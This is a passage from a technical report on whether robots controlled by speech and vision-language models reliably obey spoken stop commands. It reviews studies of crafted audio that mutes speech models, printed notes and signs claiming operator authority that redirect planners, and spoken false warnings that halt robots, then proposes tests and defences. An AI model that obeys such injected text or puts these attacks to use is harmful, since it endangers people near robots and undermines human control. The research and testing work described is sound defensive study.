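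Two attacks from 2024 are closer to what a robot would face. Raina and colleagues found a fixed 0.64-second sound that made the medium-sized version of Whisper return nothing, though it worked less well on larger versions. VRifle used ultrasound to alter a recogniser's output while a person was speaking.

### Muting a speech model with one recording

Ma and colleagues applied the muting idea to two speech language models, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. They put a short segment of computed sound *a* in front of the speech, which avoids the problem of lining up two overlapping sounds. The model receives *a* followed by *x*, and the attacker chooses *a* to maximise

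*P*(first output = end marker | *a* followed by *x*, instruction)

over the training recordings. A model that produces the end marker first has finished before it has written a word.

They computed the segment from 2,864 recordings of people reading audiobooks and tested it on 2,939 others. The table gives the percentage of test recordings for which the model returned nothing. Greedy search takes the most probable next piece of text at each step. Beam search keeps the five most promising texts at each step and picks the best at the end.

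| Length of segment | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 s | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 s | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 s | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

A 0.64-second segment that muted nothing still raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate under beam search from 5.2 to 14.1 per cent. Granite-Speech resisted better under beam search because the default settings favoured longer texts, which works against an attack that ends the text early. That protection is accidental, and it was incomplete even against an attacker who had not tried to overcome it.

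The 3.2-second segment also worked on speech quite unlike the audiobooks, muting Qwen2-Audio on 96.7 per cent of recordings from TED talks, 98.0 per cent from British television and 99.2 per cent from a collection with a wide range of speakers. The rate was between 92 and 98 per cent for French, Japanese and Chinese, and 74 per cent for German. When the researchers told the model to translate the speech or identify the speaker's gender, the muting rate on English recordings stayed at 97 per cent or higher in nearly every case, with a low of 85.2 per cent. Rewording the instruction would therefore probably not protect a robot.

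Ma and colleagues also limited the segment's loudness, and it still muted 97.2 per cent of recordings when no sample exceeded half a per cent of the maximum the file could hold. They describe such segments as effectively undetectable to listeners, but they report no listening test, and a segment's loudness in a file does little to show how loud it would be in a warehouse.

A second version of the attack replaced the model's task. The researchers told Qwen2-Audio to translate the speech into French, but the segment made it transcribe the English instead, with a word error rate of 6.3 per cent, close to the 5.2 per cent it achieves when asked for a transcript. This could matter for a robot whose model has an instruction such as "decide whether anyone wants the robot to stop". If the model returns a transcript instead of a yes or no, the next program may do nothing, even if the transcript is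 correct.

In the third version, the researchers trained the segment to mute some speakers and leave the rest alone. One segment muted 92.2 per cent of women's recordings and 14.7 per cent of men's. Another muted 71.2 per cent of men's recordings and left most women's readable. A segment aimed at English muted 85.4 per cent of the English recordings and none of the French ones. With a limit on loudness, the share of English recordings muted dropped to 21.6 per cent, but the version aimed at women still muted 85.4 per cent of women's recordings.

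Testing a robot with only one voice can miss selective muting. A male engineer could shout "stop" repeatedly with the attack running, see the robot halt almost every time, and approve it even though his female colleagues could not stop it.

Several conditions of the study favoured the attacker. Ma and colleagues had full access to the model while computing the segment, and they added it to the recordings digitally, so no sound passed through the air. The speech always began immediately after the segment. A robot's microphone is open all day, and if an attacker played the segment in a loop, it would usually overlap the shout instead of preceding it. The study did not test this case.

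This attack may also be harder if the robot's software splits the audio into short pieces. The puzzle-assembling arm of Oh and colleagues sends Whisper one second of sound at a time. A 3.2-second segment would not fit in one of those pieces, and a 0.64-second segment would leave only about a third of a second for the word after it. However, an attacker could compute a segment for pieces of that length.

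### Playing the sound through the air

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio with full access to the model. They played the sounds aloud on a laptop, recorded them on a phone and gave the recordings to the model.

In their targeted attack, the noise alone, with no one speaking, has to make the model output a chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen" or "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The attack worked every time for three phrases, two durations and two loudness limits when the noise was fed in digitally, but it never worked when the noise was played through the air. When the researchers simulated the loss of random frequency bands while calculating the noise, over-the-air success rose to 70 per cent. Adding simulated background noise to the calculation raised it to 100 per cent.

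Those percentages come from ten outputs that differed in the model's random choices. They show that the model responded consistently to the recorded sound, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond in other rooms, at other distances or with other devices.

An attacker could use this method to forge the word that releases a halted robot. It would be needlessly elaborate for forging a stop, because Steinberg and Gal found that ordinary spoken safety phrases can be enough.

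The untargeted attack is closer to suppression. The attacker plays noise while someone is talking, to make the model misunderstand them. If *E* is the part of the model that processes the features, the noise *d* should satisfy

maximise ‖*E*(*x* + *d*) − *E*(*x*)‖ subject to ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The noise is meant to push the model's internal representation of the speech as far as possible from what it would otherwise be, without aiming for any chosen text. Sadasivan and colleagues computed the noise from 100 clips, tested it on 2,000 clips of four seconds each, and compared it with random noise of similar strength.

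With the louder limit, a tenth of full scale, the crafted noise produced an average word error rate of 55 per cent, against 21 per cent for random noise. With a limit ten times lower, the rates were 28 and 21 per cent. Quiet crafted noise on top of speech was only slightly more disruptive than random noise, whereas Ma and colleagues muted nearly everything with a quiet segment placed before the speech. The two studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but the timing of the sound may matter more than its loudness.

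For the test through the air, the researchers recorded 25 speech samples and generated four outputs from each. They measured perplexity, which has a minimum of 1 and is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output. Perplexity averaged about 1 without noise, 3 with random noise and 14 with crafted noise. Telling the model to ignore background noise only reduced the average with crafted noise to 12. The instruction did not affect the targeted attack, which still produced "Hey Qwen" every time.

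Perplexity does not measure whether a particular word was transcribed correctly. In one published example, the model transcribed "This cabin was his hermitage" as "His cabin was to perimeters" but got the next words, "until the winter snows", right. The perplexity for that sentence was 79, which counts as a strong attack, yet a stop word in its second half would have reached the stop rule. The researchers give no word error rate for the over-the-air recordings, so the share of stop commands that such noise would suppress is unknown.

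They also tried three ways of cleaning up the audio, all against the targeted "Hey Qwen" sound. Raising or lowering the sampling rate by 20 per cent or more defeated the version recorded through the air. Noise reduction defeated it only at full strength. Passing the sound through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, defeated it at every setting.

The defences were tested only against an attacker who did not know about them. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that shifting a sound in time also defeats an attack, but only until the attacker accounts for shifts when computing it. They expect that an attacker could account for EnCodec in the same way. They did not test any of the three defences on the untargeted noise, the kind that would hide a shout. They report how often the attack succeeded after cleaning, but not how cleaning affected ordinary speech. Noise reduction strong enough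 to remove the attack might also remove a faint "stop" from the far end of an aisle.

Neither study used a robot or the word "stop". A limited search found no experiment in which crafted sound made a physical robot miss a stop command, but one may exist. The published results make such a failure plausible, especially for robots that use a speech model whose internals anyone can download, because attackers can use their own copy to calculate the sound.

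### How often recognisers fail without an attacker

Robots frequently mishear people in ordinary use. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), a study of a robot that handed eggs to people, speech recognition caused problems in at least nine of the 21 runs with the version that talked. One participant had to say "yes" four times before the robot let go of the egg. Recognisers have improved much since then, but some problems have little to do with the recogniser. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) counted 34 cases in which the robot did not pick up a user's speech at all, compared with 13 cases of other recognition trouble. Users had spoken too quietly or too early, or the microphone had missed them. The stop rule would receive the same empty transcript in a muting attack, so an empty transcript alone cannot show that an attack is happening.

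A robot can miss a stop command if the person speaks before it is listening. In *VoicePilot* (2024), people controlled a feeding robot by saying "Hey Obi" and waiting for a beep before giving a command. Some began before the beep, and the robot missed their first few words. A person in danger says "stop" first and may say nothing else, so a stop command should not require a wake word.

Many robots also have to distinguish an interruption from other speech. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) analysed seven interruptions that a talking robot handled badly. In three, the robot mistook the interruption for a murmur of agreement and kept talking. Two of those three contained a wake word that the recogniser got wrong. One participant tried again five seconds later, and the robot yielded at once. A mobile base moving at one metre per second would have travelled five metres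 in that time.

Small speech recognition errors matter more when they affect a negation. If the recogniser drops the first word of "don't move", the robot receives an instruction to move. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) examined software agents that act on spoken requests. The agent took a wrong action in 20 of 42 cases (48 per cent) when the recogniser got a negation wrong, and in 17 of 236 (7 per cent) when the errors were in unimportant words. The cases overlap and the number of negations is small, but the difference is large.

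*When Robots Mishear Us*, from August 2026, examines how such errors affect robots' planners. The researchers combined simulated recognition errors with two existing sets of safety tests, SafeAgentBench and POEX, and found that the errors could lead a model to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Starting a new unsafe action is a different failure from missing a stop, but the same misheard word could cause either.

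Repeating a shouted stop is a reasonable remedy for random recognition errors, but it is almost useless against an attack that mutes speech. Suppose a robot misses one shout in ten, and each miss is independent of the last. It will miss two shouts in a row only once in a hundred attempts. Under an attack that mutes 99 per cent of speech, it will miss both about 98 times in a hundred. Real errors are not fully independent, because a recogniser that fails to recognise a person's accent once is likely to fail again, so repetition helps less with ordinary errors than this example suggests.

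### A fair test on the robot

A recogniser's published accuracy is a poor guide to its performance on a particular robot. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) ran four recognisers on eight collections of difficult speech, including noisy, accented and impaired speech. Recognisers with similar scores on standard tests performed very differently on these collections, and differed in how often they output words that nobody had said. The test has to use the finished robot, with its covers on and its motors running, and the version of the recogniser that the owner will use.

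The test also needs several sound conditions, because a missed stop command under crafted noise proves little if ordinary noise of the same strength would also have caused the miss.

| Sound at the robot | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Normal working noise | How many stops the robot misses with no attacker |
| Random noise, as loud at the microphone as the crafted sound | How much of the effect comes from loudness alone |
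| Crafted sound, played before and during the shout | Whether the recogniser has a weakness that ordinary noise does not expose |
| Crafted sound, recomputed by someone who knows the robot's defences | Whether the defences work against an informed attacker |
| Ultrasound carrying noise | Whether the microphone picks up sound that people in the room cannot hear |
| Crafted sound with nobody shouting | Whether the sound causes false stops |

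The testers should vary when each shout begins, so that unusually good or bad timing of the crafted sound does not skew the results. The speakers should include women and men, cover the languages that staff speak, and shout from both behind and in front of the robot. The results should list missed stops separately for each group, since an average could hide an attack that works only against some of them. For safety, the speakers should stand outside the robot's path, with a dummy in the aisle and a colleague at the wired stop button.

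The clock should run from the start of the word until the robot stops moving, and a late halt counts as a missed stop. Saving the raw audio, transcript and motor commands for every trial lets testers find the cause. If a listener cannot make out the word in the recording, the robot needs a better microphone or a better position for it. If the word is clear but missing from the transcript, the fault is in the recogniser. If the transcript is correct but the robot does not halt, the likely fault is in the stop rule, the planner or the motion controller.

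Crafted sound is hard to test when the recogniser is a cloud service with hidden internals. Testers can compute a disturbance on a similar public model and try it on the service. If it works, they have found a real weakness, but they learn much less if it fails, because neither Ma and colleagues nor Sadasivan and colleagues established how well these attacks carry over to a model the attacker cannot inspect. The cloud provider may also replace the recogniser without telling the robot's owner, and the test results would then apply to a version no longer in use.

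## Testing whether written text can cancel a stop

Even when a speech recogniser transcribes "stop" correctly, a robot may carry on if its planner gives more weight to something in the camera image. For example, an attacker might tape up a note stating that the supervisor has cleared the robot to continue. Researchers have shown that printed text can change a planner's decisions, including a decision to stop for an obstacle. They do not appear to have published tests of whether it can make a robot disobey a person who asks it to stop.

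### How a note competes with a person

A vision-language model receives a text prompt *p* and a camera image *I*. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe its output in a form equivalent to

*y* = *L*(*V*(*I*), *T*(*p*)).

*V* turns the picture, including any writing in it, into the same kind of internal representation that *T* produces from the prompt. The language model *L* chooses its output from the two together. The representation of the picture does not record who wrote a note. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that a legitimate "Do Not Enter" sign and an attacker's sign both reach the model as pixels, with no information about their origin.

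A shouted stop may carry no more proof of who sent it than the written note does. In a design like the one Steinberg and Gal simulated, the planner receives the shout as a line of transcript, alongside the image that contains the note. The model cannot reliably tell that the shout came from a person in danger and the note from an attacker.

Written text cannot cancel a stop that bypasses the planner, such as the halt on the UR3e arm described earlier. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, describes an instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs". The conventional program around the model, however, can impose a halt regardless of the model's output.

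A tester can find out whether the stop depends on the planner by replacing the planner with a program that always answers "continue" and then saying "stop". If the robot still halts in time, written text cannot prevent the stop, and the tester only has to check whether text can restart the robot afterwards.

If the planner decides whether to stop, text might also delay the stop. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a robot's view that makes the robot's model reason for too long, so even a correct decision to stop could come too late.

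### Printed notes in a robot's workspace

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic test of printed notes. They photographed a robot arm's worktable from above. The table held red, green and blue baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. The correct action was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note lay in the same place below the baskets in every picture.

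The researchers wrote 20 attack notes, five in each of four categories. Some were plain labels, such as a notice describing a basket as the collection point. Others rewrote the sorting rule, contradicted the operator's command, or were worded as if they came from the system, an operator or a safety procedure. A further note, "Have a nice day!", served as a control.

The researchers gave each photograph and a command to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model returned an item, a basket, a list of steps and a short explanation. The researchers tested every combination of model, three table layouts, three wordings of the command and 21 notes ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the model chose what the note called for. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the three wordings.

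| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten rule | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
| Claim of authority | 72.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| All 20 attack notes | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Neutral control | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The overall rates understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one note that works. A note presented as an operator's override succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on average across the three models. Even if GPT-4o and Gemini followed it every time, Qwen must have followed it in at least about 40 per cent of trials, despite its overall rate of 5 per cent.

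The number of trials also makes the results look more precise than they are. Samarakoon and colleagues set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so repeating the same query ten times added little information. Changing the table layout had little effect either. Each model's 1,800 attack trials are therefore closer to 60 separate tests, one for each pairing of a note with a command. The gap between claims of authority and plain labels is too large to dismiss for that reason, but a different set of 20 notes could easily produce different overall rates.

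Gemini followed more of the attack notes when its command was more detailed. It followed 21.3 per cent when the command was to place a fruit in the blue basket, and 41.2 per cent when the command stated the whole sorting rule. Notes that rewrote the rule never worked when the command had not stated one, but Gemini followed 38 per cent of them when it had. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

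A stop policy with exceptions may have the same weakness. If the planner's prompt lets the robot continue once a supervisor has cleared the aisle, an attacker can write a note saying the supervisor has done so.

Not every successful attack exposed a clear error of judgement by the model. One note said that the blue basket was disabled, and a new employee who found it might well use another basket. The study measures how easily text can redirect a model, which is broader than whether the model can recognise an attack.

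### Whether Qwen overlooked the notes or rejected them

In 99.9 per cent of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and treated it as a reason to act. The explanations are weaker evidence of how the models decided, because the answer format put the explanation after the choice of basket, and a model could have been justifying a choice it had already made.

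When attacks failed, Samarakoon and colleagues also looked at the explanations. Qwen's mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2 per cent of those trials, and did not mention it in the rest. They conclude that Qwen mostly avoided the attacks by paying little attention to text in the scene, and that a more conspicuous note might work.

The paper's figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The paper states that Qwen always complied when it mentioned a note, but in 20.2 per cent of failed attacks Qwen mentioned a note and rejected it. When the percentages are converted into trials, Qwen mentioned the note about 435 times and followed it 90 times, or 21 per cent. The same calculation gives 58 per cent for Gemini and 77 per cent for GPT-4o. Qwen therefore mentioned notes less often than the other two and rejected a larger share of those it mentioned.

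A model may also have read a note that it neither mentions nor follows. Testers could repeat the trials with larger notes. If Qwen's rate was low because the model overlooked the text, the rate should then rise sharply.

### Signs that tell a vehicle to proceed

Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes by hand and did not refine them. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that worked. A language model proposed short phrases, software tried each one on the target model with several images, and a further search adjusted the signs' colours. The attacker in this study knows the planner's task prompt and can query the model, but has no access to its internals.

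The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, on images they had not used to design the signs. The driving test used street photographs, the two drone tests used simulated images, and the robot car test used a real vehicle that photographed printed signs. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
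|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

In the driving test, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

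The robot car test comes closest to showing a cancelled stop. Another vehicle blocked the car's path, and without an attack GPT-4o normally answered that the car should stop. A printed sign telling the car to proceed usually reversed that answer. In one published explanation, the model recognised that a collision was possible but still cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe.

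However, the researchers scored the model's answers to photographs and did not count collisions. Also, nobody had asked the car to stop, so the decision to stop came from the model's own view of the obstacle. In one test, with a simulated drone, the model's answers did control continuous movement. The model always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous one in 92 per cent of runs with a sign, even though the drone's height and viewing angle kept changing.

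Small changes in a sign's appearance can determine whether the attack works. In one street scene with pedestrians on a crossing, GPT-4o correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. Across the driving tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, signs in plain colours worked on GPT-4o 66 per cent of the time, and signs in optimised colours 84 per cent. For the landing drone, the corresponding rates were 26 and 73 per cent. A robot therefore does not pass the test just by ignoring the first home-made sign a tester tries.

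Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in the published examples, so an attack could stay in view of staff who can't read it.

Text can continue to affect a robot after the text leaves the camera's view. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers bearing the name of a target object around a simulated home. The robot went for the wrong object in 67.8 per cent of 59 episodes, because it stored the mistaken identification in its map and kept using it. The robot's original vision model was not vulnerable to text, so the researchers added one known to be. The figure therefore does not describe household robots in general. But a planner that keeps a written memory could plausibly carry a false "all clear" from one aisle to the next.

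### Claims of authority and plausible reasons

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) compares different wordings of an attack on simulated kitchen robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The attack was meant to make a robot break a mug and an egg instead of putting food in the fridge. The researchers inserted the attack text directly into either the robot's task instruction or its list of observations. Inserting it into the observations simulates a camera reading a sign, but without the reading errors a real camera would introduce.

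When the text claimed system authority, the robot put no food in the fridge in any of ten runs. Without an attack, it finished this assigned task in seven of ten runs. The robot carried out only half of the attacker's goal on average. A kitchen notice claiming that the mug and egg were contaminated achieved 65 per cent of the goal, but the robot always went back to its task afterwards.

An attacker who wants to cancel a stop needs the robot to continue its existing task. A plausible reason why the stop does not apply, such as a notice announcing an alarm test, might therefore work better than a claim of authority. Testers should try both kinds of wording.

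A bare command achieved 20 per cent of the attacker's goal when it came from the model's surroundings and 50 per cent when it was part of the task instruction, so the model did give less weight to text from its surroundings in this case. When the command included a claim of authority, it achieved 50 per cent by either route. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the smaller differences in the study may be due to chance.

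The attacks also worked less well when they required several steps in order. With text placed among the observations, they achieved on average 63 per cent of the goal for the two breakages, but 15 per cent for a chain of four dependent actions. An attacker trying to cancel a stop does not face that difficulty, because the robot only has to keep doing what it was doing.

In another experiment, a single call to the model chose the actions of two robots. When a notice appeared among the first robot's observations, the second robot acted on it in all five runs, and in three of five when Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the test. With a separate call for each robot, the second robot acted on the notice in none of five runs. If one planner controls a fleet through shared calls, a note in one aisle might affect how a robot in another aisle responds to a stop.

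### Warnings, second checks and masking

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against all 20 notes. The first was a warning in the prompt to ignore any text in the scene. The second was another call to the same model, which received the image, the command and the proposed plan, and corrected the plan if it departed from the command. The third, masking, used software to find text in the image and cover it with a plain colour before the planner received the image. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

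| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Second check | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The warning is easy to add, but how well it works depends on the model. GPT-4o still followed two of the notes in every trial when the command stated the full sorting rule. One note claimed that the correct basket was disabled, and the other forbade its use. A manufacturer that replaces the model in a robot would have to test the warning again.

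The second check is clearly limited because the checking model receives the same photograph, including the note. The remaining failures on Gemini clustered in notes worded as safety or calibration notices, while those on GPT-4o clustered in notes that claimed authority. Another call to the model would also delay a stop. A designer could have the robot act immediately on every decision to stop, and use the second check only when the planner decides to continue after someone has asked the robot to stop.

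Masking blocked every attack in 5,400 trials. It keeps text from reaching the planner, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the software finds the text. That was easy here because every note was printed and lay in a fixed place under a fixed camera. The warehouse robot would pass notes at an angle, in poor light or half hidden behind a parcel. Chang and colleagues say that text-reading software often fails on low-contrast writing. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test notes designed to escape detection.

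### Robots that need to read

None of the three defences reduced the models' success with the neutral note, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. The warehouse robot has to read parcel labels and aisle numbers, and it should notice a handwritten sign warning that a shelf is unstable. Masking all text would hide all of these from the robot.

Chang and colleagues measured this drawback on a software agent that edits images. A filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced the success of both misleading text and helpful text, such as a copyright warning, to zero. In slides for a conference talk on *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for vehicles, which must obey stop signs, including temporary ones.

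A model that ignores text even without a filter has the same problem. In one comparison by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7 per cent of the helpful text, although it could read the writing well enough when asked.

The proposed defence splits the work into three model calls. The first transcribes the text in the image, the second judges whether it is helpful or misleading, and the third plans the action. In tests where GPT-4o edited the images, misleading text succeeded only 0.7 to 5.3 per cent of the time across seven styles of attack, while the agent still followed 81 to 100 per cent of the helpful text. In a demonstration on a real robot arm, an unprotected GPT-4o planner moved a toy despite a handwritten note about wet paint, but raised an alert when the three calls were used.

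This design would be dangerous if it treated a stop request like any other user instruction. When the judging call classifies text as helpful, the system hides the user's instruction from the planner and acts on the text alone. One wrong judgement about a note could therefore keep the person's "stop" from reaching the planner. The judgement was right in 99.2 per cent of cases with GPT-4o but in only 71.2 per cent with DeepSeek-VL-7B, a small model of the kind that might run on a robot. Making three calls in a row also adds delay.

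A better compromise is to let written text make the robot more cautious but never less. A sign could close an aisle or slow the robot down, but it could not cancel a stop or permit a restart. The robot could still read the labels it needs for its work. An attacker could still delay it with a false "aisle closed" sign, but that is much less harmful than making it drive into someone. Ordinary software outside the planner has to enforce this rule, because if the rule is only in the prompt, the planner might follow a note instead.

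### From baskets and obstacles to a person's stop

A brief search found no test in which written text conflicted with a person's request to stop a robot. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests whether software agents obey shutdown requests, but it doesn't involve robots or signs. It adds the requests to recorded runs and gives the agent a way to verify who sent them. Without that check, an agent might carry on because it doubts the request is genuine. A robot test in which an unidentified person shouts "stop" would have the same ambiguity.

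There are good reasons to expect that text could cancel a stop. Printed notes overrode explicit commands from the operator, even though the prompt presented those commands as the robot's task. A bystander's shout to stop, which arrives as one line of a transcript, might carry less weight than those commands. The signs in *CHAI* also led GPT-4o to proceed when it had identified a possible collision.

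On the other hand, choosing the wrong basket harms nobody, and a model may be more likely to follow a note when little is at stake. Several of the most effective notes were also warnings, such as to avoid a basket for safety reasons. An attacker who writes a note to cancel a stop has to argue against caution, and Steinberg and Gal's work suggests that models give safety language a lot of weight. A person can also repeat a stop command or shout it louder, whereas each fruit-sorting command was given only once, with a single still image.

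GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so the results may also not apply to models released since. Newer models are not necessarily safer, because Chang and colleagues found that models with better perception responded more to both helpful and misleading text. Older and smaller models may also stay in use on robots for years because they are cheap and can run without a network connection.

The published rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a note would defeat a real stop request. But they are enough reason to assume that one could on any robot whose planner decides whether to stop, until a test on that robot shows otherwise.

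The test must set a spoken stop command against a written note while the robot is moving. Someone outside the robot's path says "stop" in three conditions: with no note in view, with a neutral note, and with notes that claim authority or give a plausible reason to continue. Testers compare missed and late stops between the neutral note and the attack notes to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having any text in view. They should show some notes before the command and others after the robot has halted, since the planner might keep an earlier note in memory or treat a later one as permission to restart. Varying the robot's position and the lighting between trials gives more information than repeating the same scene.

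Each series should also include genuine signs that the robot needs to obey, because otherwise a robot that cannot read would get a perfect score.

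## Testing whether false alarms can halt the robot

Written text might keep a robot moving when someone has asked it to stop, while a spoken false warning can halt a robot that has no reason to stop. Steinberg and Gal call this form of forgery semantic denial of service. The attacker doesn't need specially crafted audio, because the model responds to the meaning of ordinary safety phrases.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) groups the false-alarm attack with others that make a robot unavailable. Another survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), separates it from attacks that slow a model down by making it compute more. A robot that halts for a false warning does no extra computing, so a monitor that looks for unusually long computations would miss the attack.

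### A simulated home with false warnings

Steinberg and Gal's household robot received computer-generated pictures of rooms, seen from about half a metre above the floor, and chose among 25 actions at each decision point. To attack it, the researchers added one of 15 short phrases to the model's input. Some phrases, including three in Chinese, ordered the robot to stop, and others described a hazard such as an overheating motor. The researchers defined a hard stop as a response that halted the robot completely.

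The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and two models that anyone can download, InternVL3.5-38B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. They ran each model with seven different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One was an ordinary prompt for a home assistant, and the other six each added a rule for handling spoken warnings.

The model received the phrase in one of three ways: as transcribed speech from an unknown speaker, as transcribed speech from a verified operator, or as text in the operator's message. All three were simulated, so the results show only what the model decides after receiving the phrase.

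### How often the robots stopped

With the ordinary prompt and the five strongest injected phrases, the robots made a hard stop in 84.0 per cent of trials with Qwen, 71.0 per cent with Gemini, 70.4 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 45.0 per cent with InternVL. The average was 67.6 per cent. Without an injected phrase, they stopped in less than 0.5 per cent of trials, so the phrases caused nearly all of the halts. The rate across all the phrases was lower, from 9.6 to 40.4 per cent depending on the model, but an attacker would use the strong ones.

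Explicit orders stopped the robot much more often than descriptions of danger. With results from all seven prompts pooled, an order addressed to the robot caused a hard stop in 44.1 per cent of trials on one audio route, while a report of a structural crack did so in 1.5 per cent. The models also had different weaknesses. One Chinese order halted Qwen in 68.6 per cent of trials and GPT-5 Nano in 13.7 per cent. A tester therefore has to find the most effective phrases separately for each model and language.

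Steinberg and Gal suggest that a false warning works better when the robot's camera images cannot disprove it. A warning about an overheating motor caused a hard stop in 10.9 per cent of trials, compared with 2.4 per cent for a warning about a spill. The results for individual phrases only partly fit this explanation. A gas leak is also invisible, yet warnings about one halted the robots slightly less often than warnings about smoke (5.0 against 5.8 per cent). Whether stopping would help may matter more, since stopping is an obvious remedy for a hot motor but does nothing about a gas leak.

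The phrases also caused a hard stop more often when they arrived as audio (8.1 to 14.1 per cent of trials) than when the same words appeared in the operator's text message (2.2 to 4.4 per cent). Steinberg and Gal think the audio label makes the robot treat the words as a sensor reading. By contrast, Nagaraja and colleagues found that a bare command to break things in a kitchen worked better as part of the task instruction than among the robot's observations. An overheard warning is plausible, but a new task is more plausible when it comes from the operator. Moving speech into the operator's channel might therefore reduce false stops but make other injected commands more effective.

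### Different warnings and repeated warnings

An attacker with a loudspeaker can play more than one warning. Steinberg and Gal compared repeating the same warning with playing different ones, using the six strongest phrases. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a hard stop. The last row is calculated, as explained below.

| Warnings | Gemini | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
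| One phrase | 74.2 | 64.6 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| The same phrase twice | 75.0 | 69.4 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Two different phrases | 77.5 | 96.7 | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| The same phrase three times | 80.0 | 59.4 | 29.2 | 43.3 |
| Three different phrases | 98.3 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 90.0 |
| Calculated: three separate chances | 98.3 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 97.3 |

Repeating a phrase helped the attacker little and sometimes made the attack less effective, most clearly with Qwen. Three different phrases halted every model more often than one phrase repeated three times. Steinberg and Gal report that varying the phrases gave a two- to eightfold advantage, but in this table the advantage never exceeds 2.7 times.

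They attribute this to corroboration. One shout might be a mistake, but a stop order and a report of a hot motor look like two independent signs of the same emergency. Safety engineers also give more weight to independent signals that agree. But the planner works from a transcript, which does not show that both warnings came from the same loudspeaker.

A simpler explanation fits most of the table. Suppose that each new phrase has its own chance *p* of halting the robot, whatever the others were. Three different phrases then halt it with probability

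1 − (1 − *p*)³.

Using the single-phrase rates as *p* in this formula gives the last row, which matches the observed results for Gemini and GPT-5 Nano to the decimal and is close for InternVL. The fit is looser for two phrases, where Gemini stopped less often than the formula predicts (77.5 against 93.3 per cent) and GPT-5 Nano more often (96.7 against 87.5). Still, variety could help simply because some phrases succeed where others fail.

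Steinberg and Gal tested this explanation by mixing types of phrase. On its own, a stop order halted the robots in 19.5 per cent of trials and a hazard description in 5.2 per cent. If the phrases acted independently, two stop orders should succeed in 35.2 per cent of trials, and a hazard description with a stop order in 23.7 per cent. The actual rates were 28.0 and 31.3 per cent, so the mixed pair did better although one of its phrases was weak, a pattern that corroboration would produce. The lead from mixing was only 3.3 percentage points with two phrases, but with three it grew to 7.7 and held for all four models.

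The models' explanations are weaker evidence because, as in the fruit-sorting tests, the models gave them only after choosing an action. After two different phrases, 63.0 per cent of the explanations for stopping mentioned at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46.1 per cent after a repeated phrase.

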